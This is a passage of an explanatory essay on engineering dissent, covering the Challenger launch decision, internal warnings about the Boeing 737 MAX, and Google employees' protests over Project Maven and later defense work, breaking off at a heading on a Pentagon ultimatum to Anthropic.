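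Even Boisjoly did not think every flight had to stop. He testified that tests of the secondary ring during the first moments of ignition had made him comfortable with flying in normal conditions, meaning conditions like those of earlier flights. On January 9, 1986, Joseph Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president in charge of the boosters, certified Challenger's pair as ready to fly in a certificate that did not mention the O-rings.

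### The call on January 27

High winds prevented a launch on January 27, and temperatures as low as 18 degrees were forecast for the following night. Ebeling gathered Boisjoly and other engineers in Utah, then telephoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. McDonald arranged a conference call and told Ebeling to involve Lund, because he wanted engineers rather than program managers to make the decision.

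In a preliminary call, Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, understood Thiokol to be asking for a delay. He advised his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle program from Houston. Reinartz told the Commission that he himself decided not to alert Aldrich.

The main call began at 8:45 p.m. In *Telecon Meeting*, Boisjoly recalls that the engineers had less than an hour to prepare fourteen charts. Lund presented their conclusion that NASA should not launch until the O-rings were at least 53 degrees, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. Thiokol expected the rings to be 27 to 29 degrees the next morning.

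NASA's managers objected strongly. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation. Somebody pointed out that blow-by had also occurred on a flight in October 1985, with the rings at 75 degrees. Reinartz believed that the boosters were qualified for temperatures from 40 to 90 degrees, which conflicted with a 53-degree limit. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was creating a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. Ebeling remembered him asking, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy told the Commission that he might have used some of those words, but only to point out what a 53-degree rule would mean.

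Mulloy and the engineers were partly arguing about different things. A Marshall manager at Kennedy remarked that mornings would probably be in the fifties by Thursday, so a 53-degree limit might have delayed this flight by two days. As a permanent rule, the limit would have ruled out many winter mornings at a time when NASA was trying to show that the shuttle could fly on a regular schedule all year.

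Hardy also said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, which nearly gave the company the power to stop the launch. Kilminster used it at first, saying he could not recommend a launch his engineers opposed. After Mulloy argued that the data were inconclusive, Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line.

### The half hour in Utah

The private discussion took about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive in the room, opened it by saying they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, an engineer who supervised work on the rocket cases, walked up to the executives and sketched the joint for them again. Boisjoly put photographs of the blackened grease on the table. Both men gave up when they saw that nobody was listening. According to Boisjoly, no engineer in the room spoke in favor of launching.

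The four executives then made the decision among themselves. Brian Russell, a program manager who was there, remembers that Mason and two others quickly agreed to approve the launch and that Lund hesitated. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund then voted to launch.

Mason later said the executives had drawn confidence from a test they had not properly considered earlier. Thiokol had cut as much as 0.125 inches out of an O-ring, and it had still sealed. The worst erosion on the cold flight of January 1985 was 0.038 inches, so the ring seemed to have a safety factor of about three. Boisjoly objected that erosion had not been the engineers' main concern. A soft ring may seal even with a piece missing, but an intact ring may fail to seal if it is too stiff to move in time.

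In the statement he read to NASA, Kilminster accepted much of the engineers' reasoning. He conceded that the rings would be 20 degrees colder than any before and harder and slower to seal, and that more gas might get past the primary ring. But he said the secondary ring would stop the gas, and he concluded that the boosters would not be "significantly different" from those of January 1985.

Thiokol had financial reasons to please NASA. Its $800 million contract was up for renewal that year and included a $10 million penalty if the boosters delayed a launch, Michigan Public reports. The Commission found that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that Hardy's and Mulloy's remarks had made much difference to him. Lund said they had made him wonder what he had missed, and that doubt may explain the change as accurately as commercial pressure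 does.

### Silence on the line and McDonald's refusal

When the call resumed, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody spoke. Thiokol had muted its line during the private discussion, so the NASA managers had not heard Thompson and Boisjoly argue with their superiors. Russell told Michigan Public that his greatest regret was not telling NASA that there was a dissenting view. Boisjoly said in 1987 that he had no regrets, because he had already made his case to the people who could stop the launch.

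McDonald had been less clear during the call than he thought. He had pointed out that the cold would affect the secondary ring less than the primary one. He meant this as something to consider before choosing a safe temperature, but Hardy took it as an argument for launching.

McDonald made his objection unmistakable once NASA asked for the recommendation in writing. He believed that signing it was his job as Thiokol's senior man at the launch site, but he refused. Kilminster signed it in Utah and faxed it, so NASA still had the signature it needed. Mulloy testified that Kilminster normally signed such papers anyway.

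McDonald kept arguing after the call. He said he would cancel the launch because of the O-rings, the ice on the pad and a storm that was driving away the ships meant to recover the boosters. He added that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why NASA had launched outside the conditions the boosters were qualified for. The NASA managers told him that these were not his problems but that they would pass on his concerns. Mulloy and Reinartz then telephoned Aldrich and discussed the ships and the ice. Mulloy acknowledged that he did not mention the argument with Thiokol, which he considered a booster matter that his level of management had resolved.

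### How the burden of proof moved

NASA normally required contractors to prove that their equipment was ready to fly. McDonald testified that Marshall's reviewers had often questioned him closely about very minor defects, and he thought they were right to. But on January 27, he said, "we had to prove it wasn't" ready. Lund described the same reversal and admitted he had noticed it only several days later.

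Nobody announced the change, and Mulloy may not have thought he was making one. NASA had accepted the joint and flown it 24 times without any temperature limit for the seals, so to him the 53-degree limit was the new claim that needed evidence. The engineers thought NASA needed evidence that it was safe to launch with the rings more than 20 degrees colder than on any previous flight. Neither side had enough data to prove its case. Boisjoly admitted on the call that he could not quantify the danger. He said he had been trying since October to get more measurements of how cold rubber recovered its shape.

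Under NASA's usual practice, inconclusive data should have stopped the launch. The night before liftoff, managers instead treated such data as grounds to proceed, just as doubts about demonstrating the atomic bomb had counted in favor of bombing a city in 1945.

The engineers could not have met the new standard even with perfect knowledge. The two boosters had six field joints between them, and the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five did not fail. A prediction that all the joints would fail would therefore have been wrong. The engineers could say that the cold made a disaster more likely, but nobody had agreed how likely it had to be before NASA would wait.

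### What the charts showed and left out

One of Thiokol's charts compared the temperature forecast for Challenger's rings with those of six earlier motors. Other charts described the blow-by. Put together, they gave NASA this picture:

| Motor | O-ring temperature (°F) | Blow-by |
|---|---|---|
| Ground test DM-4 | 47 | None |
| Ground test QM-3 | 48 | None |
| Ground test QM-4 | 51 | None |
| Ground test DM-2 | 52 | None |
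| Flight of January 1985 | 53 | Heavy |
| Flight of October 1985 | 75 | Lighter |
| Challenger, forecast | 27 to 29 | Unknown |

Someone looking only at these figures could reasonably conclude that cold did not matter. The four coldest motors had no blow-by, and one of the two flights that had it was warm. The engineers had answers to both points. Workers had repaired holes in the ground-test motors' putty by hand, which they could not do on a real flight, and the soot on the warm flight was less extensive and less black than on the other. But these answers depended on judgment, and in Boisjoly's case on having seen the soot himself.

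The table also omits the flights without O-ring damage. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 earlier flights, and seven of those flights had damaged O-rings in the field joints. These seven were launched at temperatures from 53 to 75 degrees and show no obvious pattern by themselves. Adding the other sixteen, all launched at 66 degrees or above, shows that damage had occurred on all four flights below 65 degrees but on only three of the nineteen warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 250.

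The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley later used these 23 flights to estimate the danger, in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). If *p* is the chance of damage to any one of the six primary rings and *T* is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, their simplest model is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 *T*

The formula gives each ring a 3 percent chance of damage at 75 degrees, 26 percent at 53 degrees, and 82 percent at 31 degrees, which the statisticians took as the launch temperature. At that temperature, one would expect damage to about five of the six rings.

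A damaged primary ring can destroy a shuttle only if gas gets past it, reaches the secondary ring and breaks through that too. The statisticians estimated the chances of these further steps and calculated that the risk of a catastrophic joint failure at 31 degrees was at least 13 percent. Waiting for 60 degrees would have cut it to about 2 percent. The 13 percent figure is uncertain, because no shuttle had flown within 20 degrees of 31 and there were few data on the later steps. The statisticians also knew which part had failed, which nobody could have known on January 27.

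A 13 percent risk should have been more than enough to stop a launch with seven people aboard, but it also meant that the launch would probably succeed. So even this analysis would not have proved that the joint was going to fail, had someone faxed it to NASA that evening.

Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, nevertheless put much of the blame on the engineers' charts. In *Visual Explanations* (1997) he argued that the engineers had the right theory but never drew the one graph that mattered, of damage against temperature for every flight. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002) that, on the night before the launch, the engineers did not have O-ring temperatures for every flight. They also accused Tufte of mixing air temperatures with ring temperatures, and of combining erosion and blow-by in a single score when the engineers were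 worried about blow-by.

The reply is convincing about the evening of January 27, when the engineers had under an hour to prepare, but less so about the year before. Thiokol and NASA had twelve months after the cold flight to collect the temperatures of the undamaged flights, and even a rough graph based on air temperatures would have made it harder to call the evidence "inconclusive." But Tufte faults the engineers for not proving their case, when under NASA's own practice they should only have had to raise a serious doubt.

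### Two explanations of the decision

The Rogers Commission emphasized that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the objections. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore and the launch director, Gene Thomas, all testified that nobody had told them. Thomas said they would not have launched below 53 degrees if they had known. The Commission concluded that a launch would have been "highly unlikely" if the decision-makers had known all the facts.

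Officials have an obvious reason to say this after a disaster. The experience of William Lucas, Marshall's director, suggests that telling them a little more might not have been enough. At about five in the morning, Lucas learned that some people at Thiokol had at first opposed launching below 53 degrees. He also saw Kilminster's signed fax. He did not tell Moore or Aldrich, because he understood that Thiokol and Marshall now agreed. He did not hear that the engineers still objected. If Aldrich had received the same summary, he might well have reacted the same way.

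In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan tried to explain why people who knew about the damage kept launching the shuttle. She called the process the "normalization of deviance". Engineers found damage that the design was not supposed to allow, studied it and decided the risk was acceptable. When the next flight came back with similar damage, they thought they already understood it. Vaughan argued that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules in doing this, and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

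The Commission's own evidence supports much of Vaughan's account. Aldrich reviewed the old paperwork and found that the booster project did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never filed the reports that would have brought the problem to his office. Later flight reviews noted erosion only as another instance that was "not of concern". *The Challenger Accident* goes further and accuses the Commission of oversimplifying. It argues that Marshall's managers sincerely believed the joint was safe and had told their superiors so. That is a fair defense against the charge that they hid a known danger, but it does not explain why they had put aside their own engineers' warnings in 1978 and 1979.

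Vaughan's explanation fits Mulloy's behavior. After years of approving flights with damaged rings, he saw one more argument about them as something to settle at his own level. Her explanation fits Thiokol's reversal in Utah less well, because in a routine review a contractor's doubts would have kept the shuttle on the ground. Hardy's and Mulloy's reaction, the value of the contract and the way Mason ran the meeting explain the reversal better.

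### McDonald and Boisjoly after the accident

On February 10, at a closed session of the Commission, Mulloy said that everyone had concluded there was no problem with the predicted temperatures. McDonald, who was sitting at the back, interrupted to say that Thiokol had recommended in writing against launching below 53 degrees. Rogers asked him to come forward and repeat it. Boisjoly and Ebeling soon described the call to reporters anonymously, although Thiokol had ordered them not to speak publicly.

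Thiokol demoted McDonald. Congress rarely threatens an employer on behalf of an employee who suffers retaliation, but in this case members vowed that the company would never receive another NASA contract if it punished its engineers for speaking. Thiokol gave way and put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint, which he did successfully.

Boisjoly fared worse. Thiokol cut him off from shuttle work, colleagues shunned him, and he left the company. The American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its Prize for Scientific Freedom and Responsibility, according to the profile *Roger Boisjoly*, and he lectured on workplace ethics until shortly before his death in 2012. Ebeling felt guilty for thirty years about not doing more.

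### NASA's dissent procedures and Starliner

After Challenger, NASA changed its launch process so that a contractor's objections would reach the launch team, but this did not solve the wider problem of engineers' concerns going unaddressed. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia disintegrated while returning to Earth, after foam had damaged its wing during launch. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers had asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The accident investigators blamed, among other things, organizational barriers that "stifled professional differences of opinion".

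NASA then adopted a formal procedure for dissent. Team members who disagree with an important decision can support it anyway or ask for a review. In a review, the two sides present the facts and their reasoning to a higher official, who decides. The dissenter can appeal as far as the head of NASA. The agency also gave its engineering and safety authorities a line of command separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. Under these rules Boisjoly could have taken his objection past Mason and Mulloy if NASA had applied them to a contractor's staff, but he could not have stopped the launch himself.

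In June 2024, five thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it carried the astronauts Suni Williams and Butch Wilmore to the International Space Station. Four of them recovered and the capsule docked. NASA then spent much of the summer debating whether the astronauts should return in it. Its safety chief, Russ DeLoach, said he was concentrating on "combating organizational silence", even if this made the agency slower, according to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024). On August 24 NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty, because its engineers could not predict how the thrusters would perform. Officials said the decision was unanimous and the discussions were tense but not heated.

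NASA's inquiry, published in February 2026, gave a much harsher account. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reports that investigators interviewed 66 people, some of whom described yelling in meetings. One said that opposing the optimists in the program and at Boeing felt like "pushing a rock uphill". Some believed that NASA had to show that the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove that it was safe. Lund and McDonald had said the same about the Challenger decision. According to the journalist Joey Roulette, the inquiry also found that worry about Boeing abandoning the program influenced officials' decisions.

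The reforms probably contributed to the outcome. The disagreement lasted for weeks and reached NASA's leaders, who treated uncertainty as a reason against the risky choice. But they also had an unusually good alternative, since the astronauts could wait on the station and go home in a capsule built by SpaceX, Boeing's competitor.

NASA had been less cautious before it launched Starliner with a crew. Thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed flights, and the agency accepted the risk without resolving the heat problem that caused the failures, much as it had with the O-rings. When the empty capsule returned in September 2024, a thruster of a different type failed, leaving only one working backup. The inquiry found that losing that backup would have killed anyone on board.

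## Why did warnings inside Boeing not stop the 737 MAX?

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in less than five months. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, killing 157. Boeing's employees had years to object to the MAX, unlike Thiokol's engineers, who had one evening to argue against launching Challenger. They raised different problems with different managers, in separate emails and meetings, and only some of those problems were related to the crashes.

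Much of the evidence comes from the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after collecting about 600,000 pages of records. Republican members called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The staff judged Boeing harshly, but they quoted the company's own emails at length.

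### MCAS and its single sensor

The MAX was the fourth generation of an airliner first certified in 1967. It had larger engines than earlier versions, mounted in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the angle between the wings and the oncoming air grew too large, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer at the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots.

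Two sensors, one on each side of the plane, measure that angle. MCAS used only one at a time, switching sides from flight to flight. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down, and it could do so again after the pilots had corrected it. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times. Boeing also built an Air Force tanker whose version of MCAS relied on two sensors.

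Pilots could stop MCAS by cutting electrical power to the stabilizer. On the Lion Air plane's previous flight, a third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit told the crew to do this, and they landed safely. But Boeing had not told MAX pilots that MCAS existed. On March 30, 2016, the program's leaders approved a redesign that gave the software more power over the stabilizer at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee's staff could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

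Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize an MCAS failure and respond within about four seconds. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic".

### Why Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training

Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model, the A320neo, and wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the previous 737 to the MAX without simulator training. In December 2011, it signed a contract with Southwest Airlines agreeing to cut the price of each plane by at least $1 million if the FAA required that training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

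The contract made any new cockpit feature a commercial risk, because the FAA might require simulator training if the feature changed what pilots had to do. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. They recorded in their minutes that calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing had made its commitment on training more than five years before the FAA certified the plane, while engineers were still working out what pilots would need to know.

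### Curtis Ewbank's proposal

Curtis Ewbank, an engineer who worked on the MAX's cockpit systems, wanted Boeing to add synthetic airspeed, a feature the company's 787 already had. Airliners normally calculate their speed from air pressure. Synthetic airspeed is a second estimate that a computer calculates from other data, such as satellite positioning, the last known wind and the angle-of-attack sensors.

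Boeing employees were discussing using the idea on the MAX by February 2013, when a company pilot objected that making it standard "would likely jeopardize the Program directive" on training. In March 2014 an internal document recommended it for the 737 as one of eight changes meant to prevent pilots from losing control. Loss-of-control accidents and incidents had killed 1,493 people aboard Boeing aircraft between 2002 and 2011.

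Managers twice rejected Ewbank's proposal because of "cost and potential (pilot) training impact", according to his later complaint, which The Daily Herald quotes. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, gave the same reasons for the third rejection. Ewbank recalled a manager telling him in 2015 that "people have to die before Boeing will change things". Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the program, told the committee's staff that he first learned of the proposal from the press.

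Ewbank resigned in 2015 and returned in 2018, according to AirInsight's *MAX Whistleblower Identifies Additional Issues with MAX* (2020). His resignation put no visible pressure on Boeing. Fox Business' *Boeing cut 737 Max safety system to save money* reports that he feared retaliation, so he did not file a formal internal complaint until after the second crash.

Synthetic airspeed was only indirectly connected to the crashes. Its calculation uses the angle-of-attack sensors, so it might have shown the Lion Air pilots that one sensor had failed. But the Ethiopian crew diagnosed the problem correctly and still could not save the plane. MCAS would also have kept using a single sensor unless Boeing had changed that too. In his complaint, Ewbank was not sure that synthetic airspeed would have prevented the crashes, according to Plant's *Reports say Boeing insider filed safety complaint about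 Max*. The Daily Herald's *Boeing whistleblower alleges systemic problems with 737 MAX* reports that by 2020 he believed it might have.

### Ed Pierson's request to stop the line

Ed Pierson was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the MAX. He had no part in its design and did not know about the problems with MCAS. In the spring of 2018 Boeing was increasing production from 47 to 52 planes a month, and employees were working weekend after weekend. Pierson later described the state of the factory as "alarming" in his testimony to Congress, *Statement of Edward F. Pierson* (2019).

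On June 9, with 38 unfinished planes outside, Pierson emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 program. He warned that exhausted workers make mistakes and that the schedule was leading people to get around established procedures. He wrote that he was hesitant, for the first time in his life, to put his family on a Boeing plane, and he asked Campbell to shut down the production line until workers had safely finished the planes outside.

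Campbell replied the next morning that quality came before schedule and that people needed time off, but he did not stop the production line. When the two men met on July 18, Pierson said that the military would stop work over problems like these. By Pierson's account, Campbell answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Pierson retired early in August.

Boeing made a profit of between $624 million and $780 million a month from building 52 planes, based on the ratings agency Moody's estimate of its profit per plane. Other workers at Renton also asked for a pause. Managers told them it was impossible because of the effect on suppliers, airlines and the stock price, the *Seattle Times* reported that September. Pierson, a senior manager, waited five weeks for a meeting, whereas a Toyota assembly worker can pull a cord to get a problem dealt with.

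After the Lion Air crash, Pierson wrote to Boeing's chief executive and spoke to one of its lawyers. On February 19, 2019, he wrote to every member of the board, and he says none replied. The Ethiopian plane crashed less than three weeks later. He then wrote to the FAA, which interviewed him months later, and only after members of Congress had complained in public.

Pierson suspected that production mistakes had contributed to the crashes. Boeing called this "completely unfounded", according to KIRO 7, and the committee's staff found no evidence that the problems he had identified contributed. The sensor that gave MCAS false readings on the Lion Air plane was refurbished, and a mechanic in Indonesia had installed it the day before the crash. Both planes left the factory after Pierson's warning, so pausing production might have delayed them, but they would still have had the same software.

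### The employees who certified for the FAA

The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. Boeing had about 1,500 of these "authorized representatives", who checked designs against federal rules and approved them on the agency's behalf. An aircraft could not be certified without these approvals, so a representative had a form of stop authority, though only over a particular item. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016 Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91.

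One representative came close to predicting the crashes. In an email of December 17, 2015, this engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". Boeing kept the single sensor. In June 2016, after a flight on which MCAS had worked against a test pilot's adjustments, the same engineer raised the danger of repeated activation and asked what would happen if a sensor was faulty. A colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS "shuts down immediately". Participants in a meeting on June 22 concluded that no redesign was needed. Boeing later explained that its experts had expected pilots to manage the problem with familiar techniques.

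The engineer did not tell the FAA, and no rule required it. Boeing's procedures also put company managers between its representatives and the agency's specialists, which discouraged informal conversation.

The representatives could use their authority only if they found that a design broke a rule. The notes of the June meeting recorded "no real requirement violation". Under the FAA's guidance, no single part's failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, but Boeing had classed an MCAS failure as less serious than that because it assumed pilots would react quickly. The test pilot's ten-second response was evidence against that assumption. At least four representatives had seen documents that mentioned the response, and the House Transportation Committee found no sign that any of them had told the FAA.

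Dividing up the work made it harder for anyone to see the whole danger. Teal approved the 2016 redesign without knowing that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken so long to respond. He said he had relied on his engineers.

### Pressure on the representatives

In November 2016, Boeing surveyed its employees who represented the FAA, and a whistleblower later gave the results to Congress. More than 520 people took part, about a third of them. Thirty-nine percent of respondents said they had experienced "undue pressure", and four-fifths of those had experienced it more than once. Twenty-nine percent of respondents worried about the consequences of reporting it. In their comments, respondents mentioned heavy workloads, schedules and the confusion of working for both Boeing and the FAA.

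People who had felt pressure may have been more likely to answer the survey, and it does not show that pressure led anyone to approve an unsafe design. The House Transportation Committee (2019) publicized the figures on the day Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, testified. Muilenburg pointed out that 97 percent of respondents understood how to report pressure, but an employee can know the procedure and still be afraid to use it.

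Such fear is reasonable when the employer controls the representative's career. Withholding an approval delays the plane immediately, and the managers who have to explain the delay may influence the representative's pay and next assignment. Approving a doubtful design usually has no consequences for years, if ever. Under an older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, and each had a contact at the agency. One engineer who worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that the old appointees expected to lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. By the time of the MAX, Boeing chose, paid and supervised its representatives.

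They also had reason to doubt that the FAA would support them. FAA managers had overruled the agency's own specialists in Boeing's favor, including in a dispute about the MAX's rudder cables.

### How regulators stopped the aircraft

A week after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about faulty sensors but did not mention MCAS in it. The FAA soon estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency still let the plane fly while Boeing worked on new software.

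After the Ethiopian crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the United States did. On March 12, 2019, the FAA still said its review gave "no basis" for grounding the plane. It wanted evidence linking the two crashes, while other regulators thought the resemblance was enough to justify grounding. The FAA grounded the MAX the next day, after finding similarities between the two flights.

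The grounding lasted until November 2020 in the United States. Before the MAX could return, Boeing had to make MCAS compare both sensors and limit its repeated activation, which addressed the two problems the representative had raised in 2015 and 2016. The FAA also required simulator training. Boeing suspended production in January 2020, about 18 months after Pierson had asked for a pause, but it said this was because it had some 400 finished planes in storage that it could not deliver.

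### The 2020 certification law

The House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) argued that Boeing never properly addressed concerns its own people raised during the design. That December, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and requires the agency to check their assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates certain critical work.

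The law also requires the FAA to approve new representatives, lets representatives talk directly to the agency's safety advisers, and allows civil penalties for supervisors who interfere with their work. But the representatives remain Boeing employees. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but that some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and layoffs.

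In December 2022 Congress partly addressed Ewbank's concern by requiring Boeing to fit the MAX with a system that calculates an additional, synthetic angle-of-attack reading. This differs from Ewbank's idea, synthetic airspeed, but both are meant to reduce the risk of trusting a faulty sensor.

### The door plug and later whistleblowers

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 as it climbed from Portland, Oregon. Everyone survived. The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Renton had opened the panel so that others could repair rivets, and nobody had recorded the job. In 2018, Pierson had warned that people at the same factory were departing from procedures under schedule pressure, so his complaint fits this accident much better than the two crashes.

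Other well-known warnings suggested wider problems with quality, but none was about the missing bolts. Joshua Dean, a quality auditor at Spirit AeroSystems, which made the MAX's fuselages, reported badly drilled holes in a pressure bulkhead in 2022. Spirit fired him the following year. In April 2024 Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer, told a Senate subcommittee that workers were leaving unsafe gaps between sections of the 787, which Boeing denied. Sam Mohawk, a quality inspector at Renton, alleged that the factory had lost track of hundreds of defective parts.

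This time the FAA did limit Boeing's production, to 38 MAX planes a month, and raised the limit to 42 only in October 2025.

### Boeing's oversight and the court cases

In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years, so company employees are still certifying its aircraft in 2026. In September 2025 the agency proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations around the time of the door-plug accident. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to sign off on a MAX to meet the delivery schedule, even though the representative had decided it did not meet the standards.

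The criminal case over the MAX concerned what Boeing had told the FAA about MCAS. In 2021 the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly to compensate airlines, in return for a postponed prosecution. Prosecutors charged only one employee, former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. After the door-plug accident, the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty to fraud. A judge rejected that deal in December 2024. The department then agreed to drop the charge in return for $1.1 billion in payments and spending on safety. The same judge criticized this agreement but dismissed the case in November 2025, and some of the victims' families asked an appeals court to overturn the dismissal.

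## Why did Google's staff stop a Pentagon project in 2018 but not in 2026?

Unlike Boeing's employees, who raised their concerns about the 737 MAX one at a time, Google's employees protested together. In the spring of 2018, about 4,000 of them signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program, and on June 1 a senior manager announced that Google would leave the project when its contract ended. In April 2026, about 600 employees asked the chief executive to refuse classified military work, but Google signed an agreement to do such work.

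Unlike the engineers at Thiokol and Boeing, who feared that a product would fail, Google's protesters mostly feared what the military would do with working software, so no test could have settled the argument.

### Project Maven and the letter of 2018

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. The program trained AI to find and label objects such as vehicles, so analysts could focus on the footage that mattered. Google joined that September. It said its software only flagged images for people to review, and was meant to save lives and spare analysts tedious work. Critics replied that the military watches drone footage partly to choose whom to attack, so better labels would help it kill people even if a human checked each label.

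Google kept quiet about the Maven contract. In an email that later leaked, Fei-Fei Li, the chief AI scientist of its cloud division, advised colleagues not to mention AI when they announced it. She warned that the press would seize on anything that looked like AI for weapons. Most employees heard about Maven early in 2018, after colleagues raised it on internal forums. Gizmodo broke the story on March 6.

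The protesters' letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They asked him to cancel the project and to promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build technology for warfare. By mid-May about 4,000 people had signed, nearly 5 percent of the staff of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Gizmodo reported that about a dozen had resigned. More than a thousand academics eventually supported the protesters in an open letter from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who oppose autonomous weapons.

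Nine engineers in the cloud division put more direct pressure on the company. That June, Bloomberg reported that they had refused to build an "air gap", which would have cut a customer's computers off from all other networks. Google needed the feature to compete for sensitive military contracts, and managers postponed it. Most of the 4,000 signers did not work on Maven, but these nine were withholding work the company wanted from them specifically.

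On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told employees that Google would not seek another Maven contract when the existing one expired in 2019. According to Gizmodo, she said that the backlash had been terrible for the company and that it would not choose the work again. She may have said this to please her audience, but in leaked emails from the previous autumn, Google's salespeople expected the work to grow to as much as $250 million a year, so the company had not already lost interest. The evidence that employees caused the withdrawal is therefore stronger than in most such cases.

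A week later Google published its AI principles, which Alex Turner, a former researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, quotes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026). Under the heading "Applications we will not pursue", Google ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It said it would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. In October it withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles and partly because it lacked some of the required security certifications.

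Maven continued without Google. Another company took over Google's part and planned to run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service, according to an internal email that The Intercept reported in 2019. Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers, became the main supplier, and in 2024 the Army gave it a $480 million contract for the system that grew out of Maven. Employees who wanted no part in the work got most of what they had asked for, but Google's departure did not keep AI out of drone warfare, as others had hoped, and it is unclear whether it caused any delay.

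### Google's return to defense work

Google rebuilt its military business over the next few years. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose it, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, to compete for cloud work worth up to $9 billion.

Google had also signed Project Nimbus in 2021, a $1.2 billion deal under which it and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract forbids both companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular government bodies. Google could satisfy the Maven protesters by letting a contract expire, but it could not give in to a similar protest over Nimbus without breaching the contract.

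Google has said Nimbus is not meant for secret or very sensitive military work on weapons or intelligence. But training materials leaked in 2022 showed that Israeli government departments, including the defense ministry, could use Google's tools to detect faces and track objects. Both can be true, because a general cloud service can serve a military purpose without being designed for one.

In April 2024 employees opposed to Nimbus staged sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and California, and police arrested nine of them. Google fired 28 people within days, and about 50 in all by the organizers' count. It said they had disrupted colleagues' work. Pichai told staff that the office was not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". In 2018 the company had responded to the Maven letter with internal debates. A sit-in is more disruptive than a letter, but employees could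 see that managers had become less patient with protest.

In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Turner describes the remaining test as whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms, which leaves the company to decide each case. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that in May 2025 Google Cloud announced that the Pentagon had cleared its isolated (air-gapped) systems for secret work. Customers could run Gemini, Google's main AI model, on them. Nine Google engineers had refused to build this kind of product in 2018.

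### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

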